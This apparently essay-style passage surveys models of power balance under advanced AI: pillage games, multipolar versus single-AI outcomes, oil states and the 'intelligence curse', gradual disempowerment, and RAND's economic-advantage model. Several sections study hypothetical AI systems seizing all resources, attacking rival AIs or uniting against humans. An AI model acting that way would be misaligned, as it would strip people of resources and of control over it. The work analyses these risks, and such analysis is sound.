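People may also differ in strength for reasons unrelated to wealth, such as skill or weapons. *Asymmetric majority pillage games* (Kerber, Rowat and Yoshihara, 2023) studies this case for three people and finds that there is often no stable set.

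Kerber and his co-authors also defend the assumption that force costs nothing. When both sides know who would win, wealth can change hands without a fight. The losers of a democratic election, for example, usually concede instead of starting a civil war they would lose. In *Majority rule with dollar voting* (Jordan 2003), wealth buys votes instead of weapons, and any group with more than half the wealth can vote itself everything. Equal shares again survive when the number of people is a power of two, but so does any division in which one person owns half.

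### Costly attacks and strong defences

A balance is much less fragile if defending is easier than attacking. Suppose three people share 300, and attackers need more than three times their victims' wealth to win. Anyone with at least 75 is then safe, because the other two have at most 225. Every division in which nobody has less than 75 survives, including 100/100/100, 120/100/80 and 150/75/75, so a few lucky trades no longer destroy the balance.

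But this protection gets weaker as the number of possible attackers grows. For an average person to be safe from everyone else combined, defence has to multiply her strength by the number of other people, which is 2 in a group of three and 999,999 in a city of a million. In large societies, strong defence helps only if big coalitions are hard to form, and AI agents would make them easier to form.

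If fighting instead costs each attacker 100, three people with 100 each have no reason to rob one another. A division of 280, 10 and 10 also survives, since the two poor people can't defeat the rich one and aren't worth robbing. But this isn't a balance of power, because the rich person can still dictate terms to the others.

In Jung's version of the game, people can combine their strength only if they are in the same region. This makes more divisions of wealth stable among three people, such as 280 for one and 60 each for two others in separate regions. Jung considers some of these extra divisions implausible because the rich person could rob the others one at a time. The extra divisions also disappear once people look ahead.

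The usual protection against robbery is a government. Zheng (2016), in *The Optimal Degree of Centralization*, models a centre that takes some power from two regions and helps whichever one the other attacks. This can prevent war and encourage people to produce, though regions left with less power also become less productive. The political difficulty is that a government able to protect people may also be able to rob them. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chioma have 100 each and their government has forces worth 150. If Ben and Chioma attack Ana, the government can raise her side to 250 against their 200. But it could also rob any one of them alone. Two of them together could stop it, unless it bought off the third, which would give its side 250 against their 200.

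### One AI that is stronger than everyone

An AI system could upset the balance without allies. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, Gans (2018) ranks everyone by strength and lets the stronger party take everything from anyone weaker. If an AI is stronger than every human and can always use more resources, it ends up with all the resources. This can happen even if the AI starts out weak, as long as each increase in power brings in more resources than it uses up.

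Gans rules out coalitions, which makes the result much less surprising. In Gans's model, an AI with a strength of 5 can rob all ten people who have a strength of 1 each. If the ten could join forces, their combined strength would be twice the AI's.

Gans's main conclusion is more hopeful. Suppose an AI wants only to make paperclips and can improve itself only by switching on other, specialised AIs. An AI built to accumulate power would become stronger than the paperclip maker and might take its resources. The paperclip maker would therefore face the same problem as humans who build powerful AI. It would decide not to switch on the other AI and would have to get its metal by trading. But if an AI can make itself more powerful while keeping its original goal, the danger returns, and Gans leaves open whether it can.

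### One power or many

In *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), the AI researcher Beren Millidge uses "AI polytheism" to mean a world where many AI systems compete, perhaps economically or militarily. Other writers call such a world multipolar, and a world with a single dominant power unipolar. Millidge leans weakly towards expecting a multipolar world, in large part because of coalitions.

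In strategy games such as *Civilization*, the leader tends to pull further ahead, because more land supports more people and more research, which help to win more land. Against computer opponents, the leader usually wins. Human opponents notice and combine against the leader, often until the game settles into two blocs of similar strength. Millidge thinks that AI systems pursuing power would also combine against a leader. The first such system might be able to beat any single rival but not all of them together.

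Whether a coalition can stop the leader depends on how far ahead the leader gets before the others react. If capability doubles every six months, an AI with a three-month lead is about 1.4 times as capable as its nearest rival, and a few rivals can easily match it. If capability doubles every week, the same lead makes it about 8,000 times as capable, and no realistic coalition could match it. Millidge doubts that progress will be this fast, partly because training a new model still takes months and returns to research effort seem to diminish. But a breakthrough in how AI systems learn could speed up progress, and a cyberattack might cripple rival projects before they catch up.

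Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in *The Polarity Problem*, reduce the question to three lengths of time. Let A be the time the first powerful AI needs to prepare and carry out an attack, D the time a rival needs to prepare its defence, and L the rival's lag behind the leader. The leader attacks before the rival is ready if

A < L + D

and the result is then a single power. If the rival is 60 days behind, an attack takes 6 days and a defence takes 3, the leader wins easily. With a lag of 15 days, an attack that takes 30 and a defence that takes 3, the rival is ready 12 days before the attack. How long the AIs take to become powerful doesn't matter in this model, because it is the same for both.

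Unlike Millidge, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein lean towards values that produce a single power, partly because rivals in their model defend themselves separately. They also cite research on computer security suggesting that attackers have the advantage when both sides invest little, since an attacker needs only one weakness that the defender has missed. With much larger investments, the defender may find nearly all the weaknesses and gain the advantage. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* points to software that makes this outcome more realistic. The core of the operating system seL4 isolates its components from each other, so that breaking into one doesn't expose the rest, and its designers have proved mathematically that the isolation works.

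### Whether many powers would protect people

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think that humanity would be safer with many powerful AIs than with one. If each new AI has a 10% chance of sharing human values, people would have a 10% chance of a good outcome under a single ruling AI. With a thousand AIs of similar strength, about a hundred would probably be on humanity's side, and people might survive as members of a coalition, much as small countries do.

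This argument assumes that the chances are independent. If all thousand AIs come from a few companies that use similar training methods, nearly all of them may be friendly, or nearly all hostile. And a hundred friendly AIs can protect people only if the other nine hundred don't unite against them, which in the pillage game they easily could. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge another danger, that people could become casualties of long wars between AIs even if many of the AIs wished them well.

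*Multipolar AI is Underrated* lists similar objections, including constant attempts at takeover and the spread of dangerous technology. It also describes "multipolar traps", in which everyone acts sensibly for themselves but the result is bad for all. But it argues that people are too quick to see a single power as the safe alternative. One organisation in charge of everything could make its values permanent, attract ruthless people to its top jobs, and fail everywhere at once. Trying to create one could also be dangerous, because rivals who expected a takeover might attack first. The essay concludes only that many powers may be the lesser evil and deserve more attention, which seems fair.

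Neither outcome is a universal balance, however. In Jordan's model, two companies that each own half the world are perfectly balanced, and everyone else has nothing. Several independent powers would help ordinary people if they had to compete for people's labour, business or votes, but if machines supply everything the powers want, the powers can balance one another without offering people anything.

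### Trade instead of conflict

People might be safer if AI systems had something to lose by attacking them. Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, who co-wrote *The Polarity Problem*, make this case in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They argue that AIs whose goals conflict with human goals should be able to own property, make contracts and sue people who harm them, so that peace is more profitable than conflict. Companies already have these rights, though they aren't human.

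Suppose humans and AIs each get 3 if both keep the peace and 1 if both attack. If only one side attacks, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Attacking is better whatever the other side does, so both attack and get 1. If peace also brings trade worth another 4 to each side over the years, mutual peace is worth 7 to each, and neither side wants to attack as long as it expects the other not to. An AI needs legal rights for this to work, because it can't count on future payments if people are free to confiscate its earnings or delete it.

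The argument is strongest while humans still have something valuable to sell. Suppose a family's land yields 10 a year when they farm it and 100 when an AI runs it. The AI keeps 80 if it rents the land for 20, and 100 if it seizes it. It would prefer to trade only if seizing the land cost more than 20 a year. Strong defences or reliable courts could make seizure that costly, so gains from trade add to such protection but don't replace it. The same rights would allow AI systems to accumulate wealth, and where wealth brings strength, the terms of trade could gradually shift in their favour.

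### Power from the ability to destroy

The remaining source of power that Trammell and Patel mention is the ability to break things, which people with nothing to sell might still have. In the basic pillage game, someone without wealth has no strength, but a person who could shut down a power grid would have some even if she owned nothing. The owners of the machines might then hesitate to cut off her income.

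Giving everyone this capacity would be extremely dangerous. If five billion people could each cause a disaster and one in 100 million tried in a given year, there would be 50 attempts a year. Open-weight models and other cheap AI tools put attacks within reach of more people. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* predicts that as attackers increasingly use AI to find security flaws, defence will become too complex for people to manage alone. It suggests paying those who use AI to find and report the flaws. The threat of such attacks is a good reason to spread defensive tools as widely as possible, but it is much harder to see how the attacks would improve an ordinary person's position in a negotiation.

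A threat of destruction is also a poor substitute for a strike. When Chioma and the other nurses walk out, the hospital can get their work back by agreeing to better terms. Someone who threatens the power grid can offer only to leave it alone, and her threat gives the authorities a strong reason to watch her closely or disarm her.

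## Oil states and the loss of workers' leverage

A hospital bargains with its nurses because it can't run without them, and rulers have often had to bargain with their subjects for the same reason. A king who wants to fight a war needs soldiers, as well as farmers and merchants who earn enough to pay for them. Historians have traced demands for representation in early modern England and France to the crown's attempts to raise taxes.

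In an oil state, a few thousand workers with imported equipment may produce most of the government's income, so the ruler has less reason to care whether everyone else is healthy, educated or willing to pay tax. Political scientists call such a country a rentier state because its government lives on resource income and depends little on taxing its people's work. Full automation could put every government in a similar position. Oil states are therefore the nearest thing we have to evidence on how rulers treat people whose work they don't need.

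### Does oil keep dictators in power?

*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) suggests three ways oil might hold democracy back. A dictator with oil money can keep taxes low and hand out favours, so fewer people demand a say in government. He can also pay for more police and soldiers. And growth from oil may not bring the social changes that tend to produce democracy, such as wider education and more specialised jobs.

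Ross tested the link on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He scored each country's democracy from 0 to 10 and compared the score with its reliance on fuel exports five years earlier, allowing for income, religion and several other differences. A rise of one standard deviation in oil reliance lowered the score by 0.49. A country as dependent on oil as Nigeria or Kuwait would lose about 1.5 points. The effect was larger in poorer countries. An oil find worth $10 billion a year would lower the score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if the average income was $800, but by only 0.16 if it was $8,000.

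Food exports were associated with slightly more democracy. This fits the idea that labour matters, because farming employs far more people for the same export income and sends less of that income directly to the government.

But Saudi Arabia and Denmark differ in many ways besides oil, and no list of controls can capture them all. One remedy is a method called fixed effects, which in essence compares each country with its own past. When Ross used it, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant.

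Haber and Menaldo (2011) based a larger challenge on this weakness in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* They used records going back as far as 1800 to follow 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals. Resource wealth was associated with less democracy in eight of them and more in 19, with no clear pattern in the other 26.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reran Haber and Menaldo's analysis on the same data and found that the result depends on the period. From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without much oil became democratic at almost exactly the same rate. After 1980, countries without much oil became democratic more than twice as often. The oil states had also become somewhat more democratic, so they looked unharmed when Haber and Menaldo compared them only with their own past and not with countries that had little oil.

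Andersen and Ross think the change came from nationalisation. Until the late 1960s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in poorer countries. By one estimate, governments' share rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. Andersen and Ross admit they can't prove this explanation, but if it is right, oil began to hinder democracy only when the money started going to governments. That raises a concern about plans to put AI companies' shares into a public fund, which would give a government the same kind of income. The finding mainly concerns dictatorships, though, and the studies they cite find no average effect on countries that are already democratic. They estimate that even among authoritarian oil producers, oil explains only about 4.5% of the variation in democracy scores since the mid-1980s.

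Some researchers still doubt that oil hinders democracy. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, find no robust long-run effect of oil income on three measures of democracy. In Latin America, oil-rich countries have been more democratic on average than their peers, according to *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, which draws on work by the political scientist Thad Dunning. Dunning's explanation is that rich families in very unequal countries fear democracy less when oil can pay for public spending, because voters then have less reason to take the families' property. This may not hold for AI, because a government can spend its oil money without taking it from anyone, while AI profits would belong to private owners.

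Most of the evidence still suggests that oil tends to make authoritarian governments last longer. Ross (2015) reaches this conclusion in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, a review of research since 2001. He cites an analysis that combined 246 estimates from 29 studies and found that oil has a robust negative effect on democracy.

It is less certain that taxation is the reason. The political scientist John Waterbury objected that heavy taxes in the Middle East had caused revolts but hardly any demands for democracy. But in a field experiment with 1,863 villagers in Indonesia, published in 2013, Laura Paler found that villagers who experienced taxation did more to monitor their officials, while those who experienced a windfall did not.

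### Norway and Equatorial Guinea

Norway found its first big oil field in 1969. It had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905, with a capable civil service, little corruption, working courts and a press that watched the government. The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden lists these advantages to explain why other countries may find Norway hard to copy. Drago and Laine quote him for the same purpose in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays that compares AI with oil. When they wrote, Norway's oil fund was worth over $300,000 per person.

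Equatorial Guinea had none of these institutions. It became independent from Spain in 1968, and its first president soon banned all other parties and killed or drove out a large part of the population. His nephew, Teodoro Obiang, overthrew him in 1979 and was still in power when large-scale oil production began in the 1990s. No independent court, parliament or newspaper could make Obiang account for the oil money, and a small group around him kept it.

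Oman, another autocracy, had about the same resource income per head as Equatorial Guinea, slightly above $8,000 a year between 1995 and 2014. Yet by 2010 only 9 in every 1,000 young children died in Oman, compared with 109 in Equatorial Guinea. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog argue that rulers share oil money when they fear a revolt, and Sultan Qaboos took power in Oman during one in 1970. Omanis got hospitals and schools because they could revolt, but little say in how he ruled.

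The institutions a country has before it finds oil seem to matter a great deal. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. This is encouraging for today's democracies, but Norway has never had to do without its people's work. Oil provides only about 30% of its government's revenue. Norwegians still teach, drive buses and serve in the army, and they can go on strike.

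### The intelligence curse, step by step

Drago and Laine argue that AI could do to every country what oil did to the worst-run petrostates. Their argument has five steps:

1. Companies stop hiring beginners. If an AI system does a junior analyst's work for $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the analyst costs, a firm first leaves vacancies unfilled and later dismisses people. It works upwards until only the top executives remain, and a few firms eventually replace them too.
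2. Money buys talent directly. An investor today has to find gifted people and persuade them to take the job. Anyone who can pay for the computers can copy a gifted AI. People without capital therefore lose the usual ways to rise, as Laine had argued in 2024.
3. Governments draw more of their revenue from companies that make or use AI, and less from people.
4. Schools, clinics and unemployment benefits stop paying for themselves, because a healthy and educated population no longer produces much tax.
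5. People who have lost their incomes can't make demands, so they depend on charity.

The third step is easy to check. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average member country of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Drago and Laine would see a sign of the curse if that share grew to resemble oil's share of revenue in Norway or in Saudi Arabia, where it is 75%.

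Drago and Laine expect AI to be worse than oil in two respects. It won't run out, so governments have less reason to develop other sources of income. It could also replace officials and soldiers, whom even Obiang needs. New technologies can also change which kinds of society can compete, as in their example from the history of weapons. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite of chariot warriors could dominate the battlefield. Iron later made it possible to arm much of the population, and power and wealth became less concentrated, a change that robot soldiers could reverse.

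The fourth step is the most doubtful. Democracies already spend heavily on people who will never repay the cost. Drago and Laine accept that culture and institutions can resist economic incentives for a long time, but they claim that the incentives usually prevail in the end.

Drago and Laine's programme to prevent this has three parts, which they call avert, diffuse and democratise. Averting catastrophes comes first because people frightened by an engineered pandemic or an out-of-control AI might accept a single authority over all AI. They would rather reduce the danger directly, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA, checking wastewater for new germs and using AI to rewrite insecure software.

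To diffuse AI, Drago and Laine want developers to build tools that make workers more productive instead of replacing them, and to distribute models, data and hardware widely. Later, each person would have an AI system that has learned their judgement and earns money for them, which the state would tax as that person's income. They would also ban AI systems from owning assets or sitting on company boards. By democratising, they mean strengthening institutions so that voters can still direct them when governments have less economic reason to care about their citizens.

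Diffusion mainly delays the loss of workers' leverage, as Drago and Laine acknowledge. A company has no reason to keep a person in charge of a tool once the tool works better alone. If Ana's AI earns money without her judgement, it is a piece of capital, and someone with a thousand such systems can outbid her.

She may also have less time than Drago and Laine hoped. In April 2025 the length of software tasks that AI could complete was doubling about every seven months, and on that trend they expected it to be almost nine years before systems could reliably complete year-long tasks. METR's "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure" (November 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that pace, the same progress takes roughly half as long.

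### Are workers already losing leverage?

Drago and Laine predict in their first step that beginners will suffer first, and there are some signs of this. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026), in "No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...", found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France (October 2026), in "Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people", reported that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations, but found no discernible fall in total headcount.

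AI may not be the main cause of the decline in youth hiring. Statistics Canada found that hiring of young people had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI ("StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline", Head Topics, November 2026).

These figures measure jobs, but leverage can change even if nobody loses a job. A young graduate with fewer openings has less of it, while experienced workers still seem to have plenty. In October 2024, about 45,000 American dockworkers went on strike for three days and won a 62% pay rise over six years. Their union was then able to negotiate limits on port automation because machines couldn't yet replace its members.

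### How losses in one area could spread

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends the argument from work and government to culture. People steer all three partly on purpose, by voting, boycotting or going on strike, and partly without trying, because economies, states and cultures have always needed people to function. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of the economy and labour receives about 60% of national income, so the economy has to supply much of what ordinary people want.

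Culture has depended on people too. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them or lose to a healthier rival. If AI systems write, recommend and read most of what circulates, a harmful idea could keep spreading regardless of what it does to the people who believe it.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that losses in one area cause losses in the others. Suppose a company replaces its staff with AI and spends some of the savings on lobbying and advertising. It gets looser rules and a friendlier public, which allow it to automate more. As long as each company and government keeps choosing the option that works better for it, this can happen without anyone planning a takeover or any AI system disobeying its owner.

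The obvious remedies can move the problem somewhere else. The state could pay dismissed workers an income, but they would then depend on a government that no longer depends on their taxes. If the government also protected them from AI propaganda, it would gain power over what they read. Giving voters more direct control would help limit that power, but it would also make the government more vulnerable to whoever influences the voters.

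In the milder outcome, people become richer while losing influence. In the worse one, AI systems outbid them for land and energy until many can't afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

The links between the three areas could also work in people's favour. A government that still answers to its voters can tax automated companies and limit their lobbying, and a public that distrusts those companies can elect such a government. Kulveit and colleagues accept that such influence can serve good or bad ends, but argue that AI weakens people in all three areas at once, so no area stays strong enough to rescue the others. Their argument also assumes that AI keeps improving. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, says they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled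 while judges, nurses and soldiers were still human, much of the feedback between the areas would stop.

### Owners who don't run anything

People might avoid depending on the government if they owned the machines. Beren Millidge doubts that ownership would preserve their power, because landed aristocrats owned most of the capital when the Industrial Revolution began and still lost their dominance within 100 to 200 years.

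Millidge gives several reasons. The new wealth was in factories and railways instead of farmland, and much of it went to newcomers who started small and reinvested their profits. An aristocrat could have bought shares in everything, but the companies that grew most were often new, and their founders kept large stakes. If 1% of the existing owners' share of the economy passes to newcomers in each round of growth, the owners have half of it left after 69 rounds. If 10% passes to newcomers each round, the owners have less than half left after seven. The people who run a company also know far more about it than its shareholders do, and AI managers would widen that gap.

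Some British landowners did well because they had coal under their fields or owned large parts of London, and a few of those families are still among the richest in the country. But as a class, landowners lost power, mainly to industrialists and then to voters, whose labour the factories and armies needed. After full automation, ordinary people couldn't gain power in the same way. The new holders of power would be the founders of AI companies, or AI systems that had begun to accumulate their own property.

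Alexis de Tocqueville argued in 1856 that French peasants came to hate the nobles' privileges because the nobles had stopped governing the countryside but still collected their dues. Alaska's dividend, Roemer's coupons and the American accounts for newborns would all similarly make people owners with no duties. The people or AI systems that ran the economy might come to see the payments as a pointless cost. But the recipients would be the whole population instead of a small caste, so they would be much harder to single out. Millidge also expects people's political power to last longer than their economic power, and their living standards to rise for some time even as their share of the economy shrinks.

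### Can people keep power if nobody needs their work?

Retired people have a good deal of political influence although few of them work, because politicians need their votes. Elections make every adult useful to anyone who wants to govern, and votes, unlike skills, are distributed equally. If democracies remain democracies, votes may give people enough leverage even if they lose the leverage they have as workers.

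Voters control a president only if he can be made to leave office when he loses. At present, he would need thousands of officials, police officers and soldiers to help him stay, and many of them would refuse. If he commanded machines that obey any order, he could stay without their help. Voters would keep control only if the machines were built to refuse unlawful orders and no single person could change their instructions.

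People may also stay in demand for some jobs, such as teaching, because many parents will want a human teacher however good the software is. Drago and Laine reply that this demand is useless if governments no longer have a reason to fund schools and parents have no money to pay for them. That is too strong for a country where everyone receives a dividend, because parents could spend it on teachers. They also concede that if even a small fraction of people remained useful, states would have some reason to educate everyone to find them. Those few would still hold most of the leverage, because they couldn't win anything for other people by refusing to work.

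Being needed has never guaranteed power. Foreigners do most of the work in Qatar, and the economy would stop without them, but they can't vote, and the government can deport anyone who causes trouble. Landowners also needed their serfs, who had little power. Work gives people leverage only if they can refuse it together and survive doing so, so workers' leverage is badly out of balance even before full automation.

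Under full automation, workers' leverage can't be balanced in any useful sense, because everyone's work would be equally unnecessary and nobody would gain power from that equality. A law could still make people necessary, for example by requiring a jury of randomly chosen citizens to approve any cut to the citizens' dividend or any use of force by automated police. Machines might make better decisions, but those decisions wouldn't take effect without the jury's approval, and every citizen would have the same chance of serving on it.

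A power of this kind is easy to divide equally, but the people who hold it can't enforce it themselves. A jury's refusal matters only if the machines obey the jury, whereas a strike hurts an employer whether or not a court upholds it. People would have to get such rules into law, and into the machines, while employers and governments still lose something when people stop working.

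## Competition between countries and RAND's model of economic advantage

A jury of American citizens could protect an American dividend, but it would not help people elsewhere. In the hopeful picture, a farmer in a country with no AI industry can turn down a bad offer just as the bus driver can, so the balance has to hold between countries as well. Even if every country shared its wealth equally at home, one country might own nearly all the machines, and the balance between countries could fail.

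*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), written for RAND, an American research organisation, models how this could happen. Two blocs compete, a leader and a follower, and each can be a single country or a group of allies. AI in the model can do any job that a person can. A decisive economic advantage is a self-reinforcing lead in which the income gap keeps widening and, barring a large outside shock, no policy the follower could realistically adopt would close it in time. The lead may be small, but it must be growing, so a large lead that is shrinking doesn't count. A decisive advantage gives the leader the capacity to dominate, whether or not it wants to.

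### How a lead feeds on itself

The model tracks three gaps between the blocs: how good their AI is (x), how widely their economies use it (z) and how much hardware they have to run it on (h). Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio, so 0 means that the blocs are equal and 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much. Once the leader's initial head start has faded, and as long as hardware is plentiful, the gaps change according to

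dx/dt = λ₁x + βz

dz/dt = λ₂z + ρx

dh/dt = λ₃h + μy

where y is the income gap. The λs describe what each gap does by itself. If the follower copies the leader's technology, λ₁ is negative, and a value of −0.14 halves the technology gap in about five years. If better AI helps the leader build still better AI, λ₁ can be positive. The other constants link the gaps to one another. Using AI widely produces experience that improves it (β), better AI attracts more use (ρ), and a richer bloc can buy more hardware (μ).

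Income also depends on ordinary capital, such as factories. With k as the gap in capital per person,

y = 0.3k + 0.7(x + z)

If investment responds quickly, k and y both soon equal x + z. Slower investment means the income gap takes longer to open, but as long as hardware is plentiful, it can't stop a lead that is already self-reinforcing.

Suppose the technology and deployment gaps are equal, and each would shrink by 20% a year if nothing else happened. If β and ρ are both 0.1, each gap adds 10% a year to the other, so both shrink by 10%. If β and ρ are 0.3, both grow by 10%. A leader that starts with twice the follower's income is only about 10% richer after 20 years in the first case, and nearly 170 times as rich in the second. In general, the blocs converge if

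λ₁ + λ₂ < 0 and λ₁λ₂ > βρ

The second case fails because 0.04 is less than 0.09. The leader pulls away even though the follower keeps copying its technology.

A shortage of hardware slows this down, because a bloc learns only from the AI it can actually run. But the shortage can also protect the leader, since the richer bloc can buy its way out faster. When hardware is the limit and investment responds quickly, convergence also requires

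λ₁(λ₃ + μ) > βμ

With λ₁ and λ₃ at −0.2 and β at 0.3, the gap closes if μ is 0.05 and widens if μ is 0.1. Sytsma compares a μ of 0.1 to a wartime effort in which a country puts 10% of its output into AI hardware.

### 4,000 simulated races

Nobody knows the true values of these constants, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and simulated 4,000 races, each lasting 20 years. The leader's head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. The shortest and longest gave these results:

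| Head start | Investment | Blocs converge | Gap widens but stays under 100 times | Gap reaches 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 3 months | Slow | 24% | 38% | 39% |
| 24 months | Fast | 22% | 16% | 62% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20% | 21% | 58% |

A longer head start hardly changed how often the gap widened, but it made the gap widen further when it did. In the middle group, the leader was on average only about 1.3 times as rich as the follower after 20 years. If the leader's income were instead a hundred times the follower's and it spent 10% of that on hardware, the follower would have to spend its entire income for ten years to match one year of the leader's spending.

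These percentages depend heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they aren't forecasts. Sytsma let λ₁ take any value from −0.30 to 0.50 with equal probability, so about 62% of the races should include AI that widens the leader's technological lead by improving itself. Of the 2,024 races that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 included such AI. The gap therefore appeared in roughly 78% of the races with self-improving AI and 5% of those without it. The upper limit of 0.50 rests partly on an assumption that the leader keeps a quarter of the speed-up from self-improvement after others have copied what they can.

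The model also leaves out trade in goods and any third bloc that could change sides, and its constants stay fixed during a race. Sytsma notes that if copying became easier as the gap grew, the gap would level off at some very large size instead of growing forever.

Sytsma also tested what the follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. One policy restricted the leader's access to chips and made its hardware harder to expand. At medium strength, this prevented a hundredfold gap in 67.5% of the cases without self-improving AI, but in only 6% of the cases with it. A milder policy, which kept the leader's AI out of other countries' markets, prevented the gap in about 15% of the cases without self-improving AI and under 1% of the cases with it. Starting earlier helped, often more than using a stronger version of the same policy later.

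### Could one country outgrow everyone else?

Tom Davidson considers a simpler route to dominance in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. He tentatively argues that a country could come to produce over 99% of the world's output without attacking anyone or breaking any international rule.

When growth is proportional to an economy's size, a country that starts twice as large as another stays twice as large, because both grow by the same percentage. Rich economies have grown roughly like this. After full automation, a country could also turn its output into more workers, in the form of AI and robots, so larger economies might grow by a higher percentage. In the simplest version, growth is proportional to size squared:

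dY/dt = kY², so Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t)

Let k be 0.1, and let the two economies start at 2 and 1.

| Time | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 to 1 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 1.25 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 4 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 to 1 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.82 | 11 to 1 |
| 4.9 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 to 1 |

The larger economy would become infinite at time 5, so something has to interrupt the process before then. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth this much, so the process may never start.

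Trade could reverse the result. If there were two more countries of size 1, and the three small countries traded so freely that they worked as one economy, they would start at 3 against the large country's 2 and have 30 against 5 by time 3. They can outgrow the large country by excluding it from their trade, whereas a coalition in the pillage game has to take its wealth. The United States has about a quarter of world output, so with that share it couldn't outgrow the rest of the world if the rest united. But if its output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, much as Britain's did during the Industrial Revolution, it would have about 70%. Together with its allies, it already has more than half.

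No country can make advanced chips alone, so cutting off trade would be expensive. Davidson imagines output falling by two-thirds everywhere, which would leave each country's share of world output unchanged. If economies doubled every year, they would recover in less than two years, and a government seeking dominance might accept the loss.

Davidson finds copying the most convincing obstacle. Imitating a technology is easier than inventing it, which is how Japan and China grew so quickly in the twentieth century. American AI companies would also want to sell their services abroad. If they compete to advise German factories on building robots, those robots and the next generation they build will be in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to block sales that make its companies richer. Davidson thinks this would take a large and well-coordinated effort, most plausibly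 by the United States and its allies against authoritarian countries or by a small group that had seized power.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* expects copying to be much harder once AI systems do the research, because no human employees would know the secrets and AI systems could more easily be kept from leaking them. This is plausible for research methods, but less so for robots and chips, which a buyer can take apart.

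Limits on technology and resources would eventually stop the leader's growth too, and other countries could then catch up. Expansion into space might prevent that. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that claimed most of the solar system while it was temporarily ahead could make its lead permanent. Other countries might insist that a country with 60% of world output take no more than 60% of the resources in space, which would preserve the imbalance without increasing it.

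A bloc that outgrew the rest could also split. If 51 of 100 equal people form a bloc and leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this may prefer not to form the first bloc. Davidson doubts that the risk of a split would deter a bloc held together by a strong ideology, or a single country whose government can prevent a breakaway.

Even one company might outgrow the rest of the world, although Davidson thinks this is unlikely. Suppose it has a monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion worth of machines that can build more machines. If the machines double every month, the company will have $512 trillion worth after nine months, more than the roughly $400 trillion of productive capital in the rest of the world. It will have only about $1.7 trillion worth by then if they double once a year.

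### Who has the models and the computers

At the end of 2026, the strongest AI models on sale come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The Irish Times' *AI might kill us all but we want it now* (2026) explains that American developers mostly keep their models on their own servers and decide who may use them and at what price, while China's models are open-weight.

The computers needed to run any of these models are even more concentrated. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimated that in March 2025 the United States had about 75% of the computing power in AI supercomputers and China about 15%, though their data covered only a fraction of the world's total. *Artificial Intelligence for the few*, by Vili Lehdonvirta and colleagues at Oxford, calls the few rich countries with the necessary hardware the "Compute North". Countries in the "Compute South" have to rent it, which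 gives the North more influence over prices and rules. Having a data centre doesn't guarantee a country control, because a foreign company may own the computers and decide which models run on them.

The supply chain for AI is spread across more countries than the leading developers are. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, and it depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Neither Taiwan nor the Netherlands has a leading AI developer, but either could seriously harm the countries that do by cutting off supplies.

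### A plan for middle powers

A plan in Forethought's newsletter would use this kind of leverage to secure lasting protection for middle powers such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. It assumes that American companies will probably be the first to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). In the first stage, the middle powers would keep as much economic and military strength as they can, mainly by securing access to the best AI. In the second, they would ensure that superintelligence refuses to help the United States or China crush them.

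The United States might agree to the first stage because it needs help to stay ahead of China. Middle powers can offer chips, diplomatic support and military cooperation. In return, they would demand access to AI on the same commercial terms as American firms, and comparable access for their armed forces. If the United States refused, they would have to be willing to sell their chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. The plan acknowledges that this is far outside what most politicians would consider today.

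The Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan would also find it hard to make the threat together, because Washington could offer one of them better terms than the others, and each would be tempted to settle first. Taiwan can hardly threaten to side with China, which claims its territory.

Middle powers could also buy guaranteed access from the companies. A government might invest billions in an AI developer once its shares are publicly traded, or help it build data centres. The company would gain capital and customers, and operations abroad would strengthen its position against its own government. Forethought gives the example of the US government's threats against Anthropic over the company's refusal to let its AI be used for legal mass surveillance.

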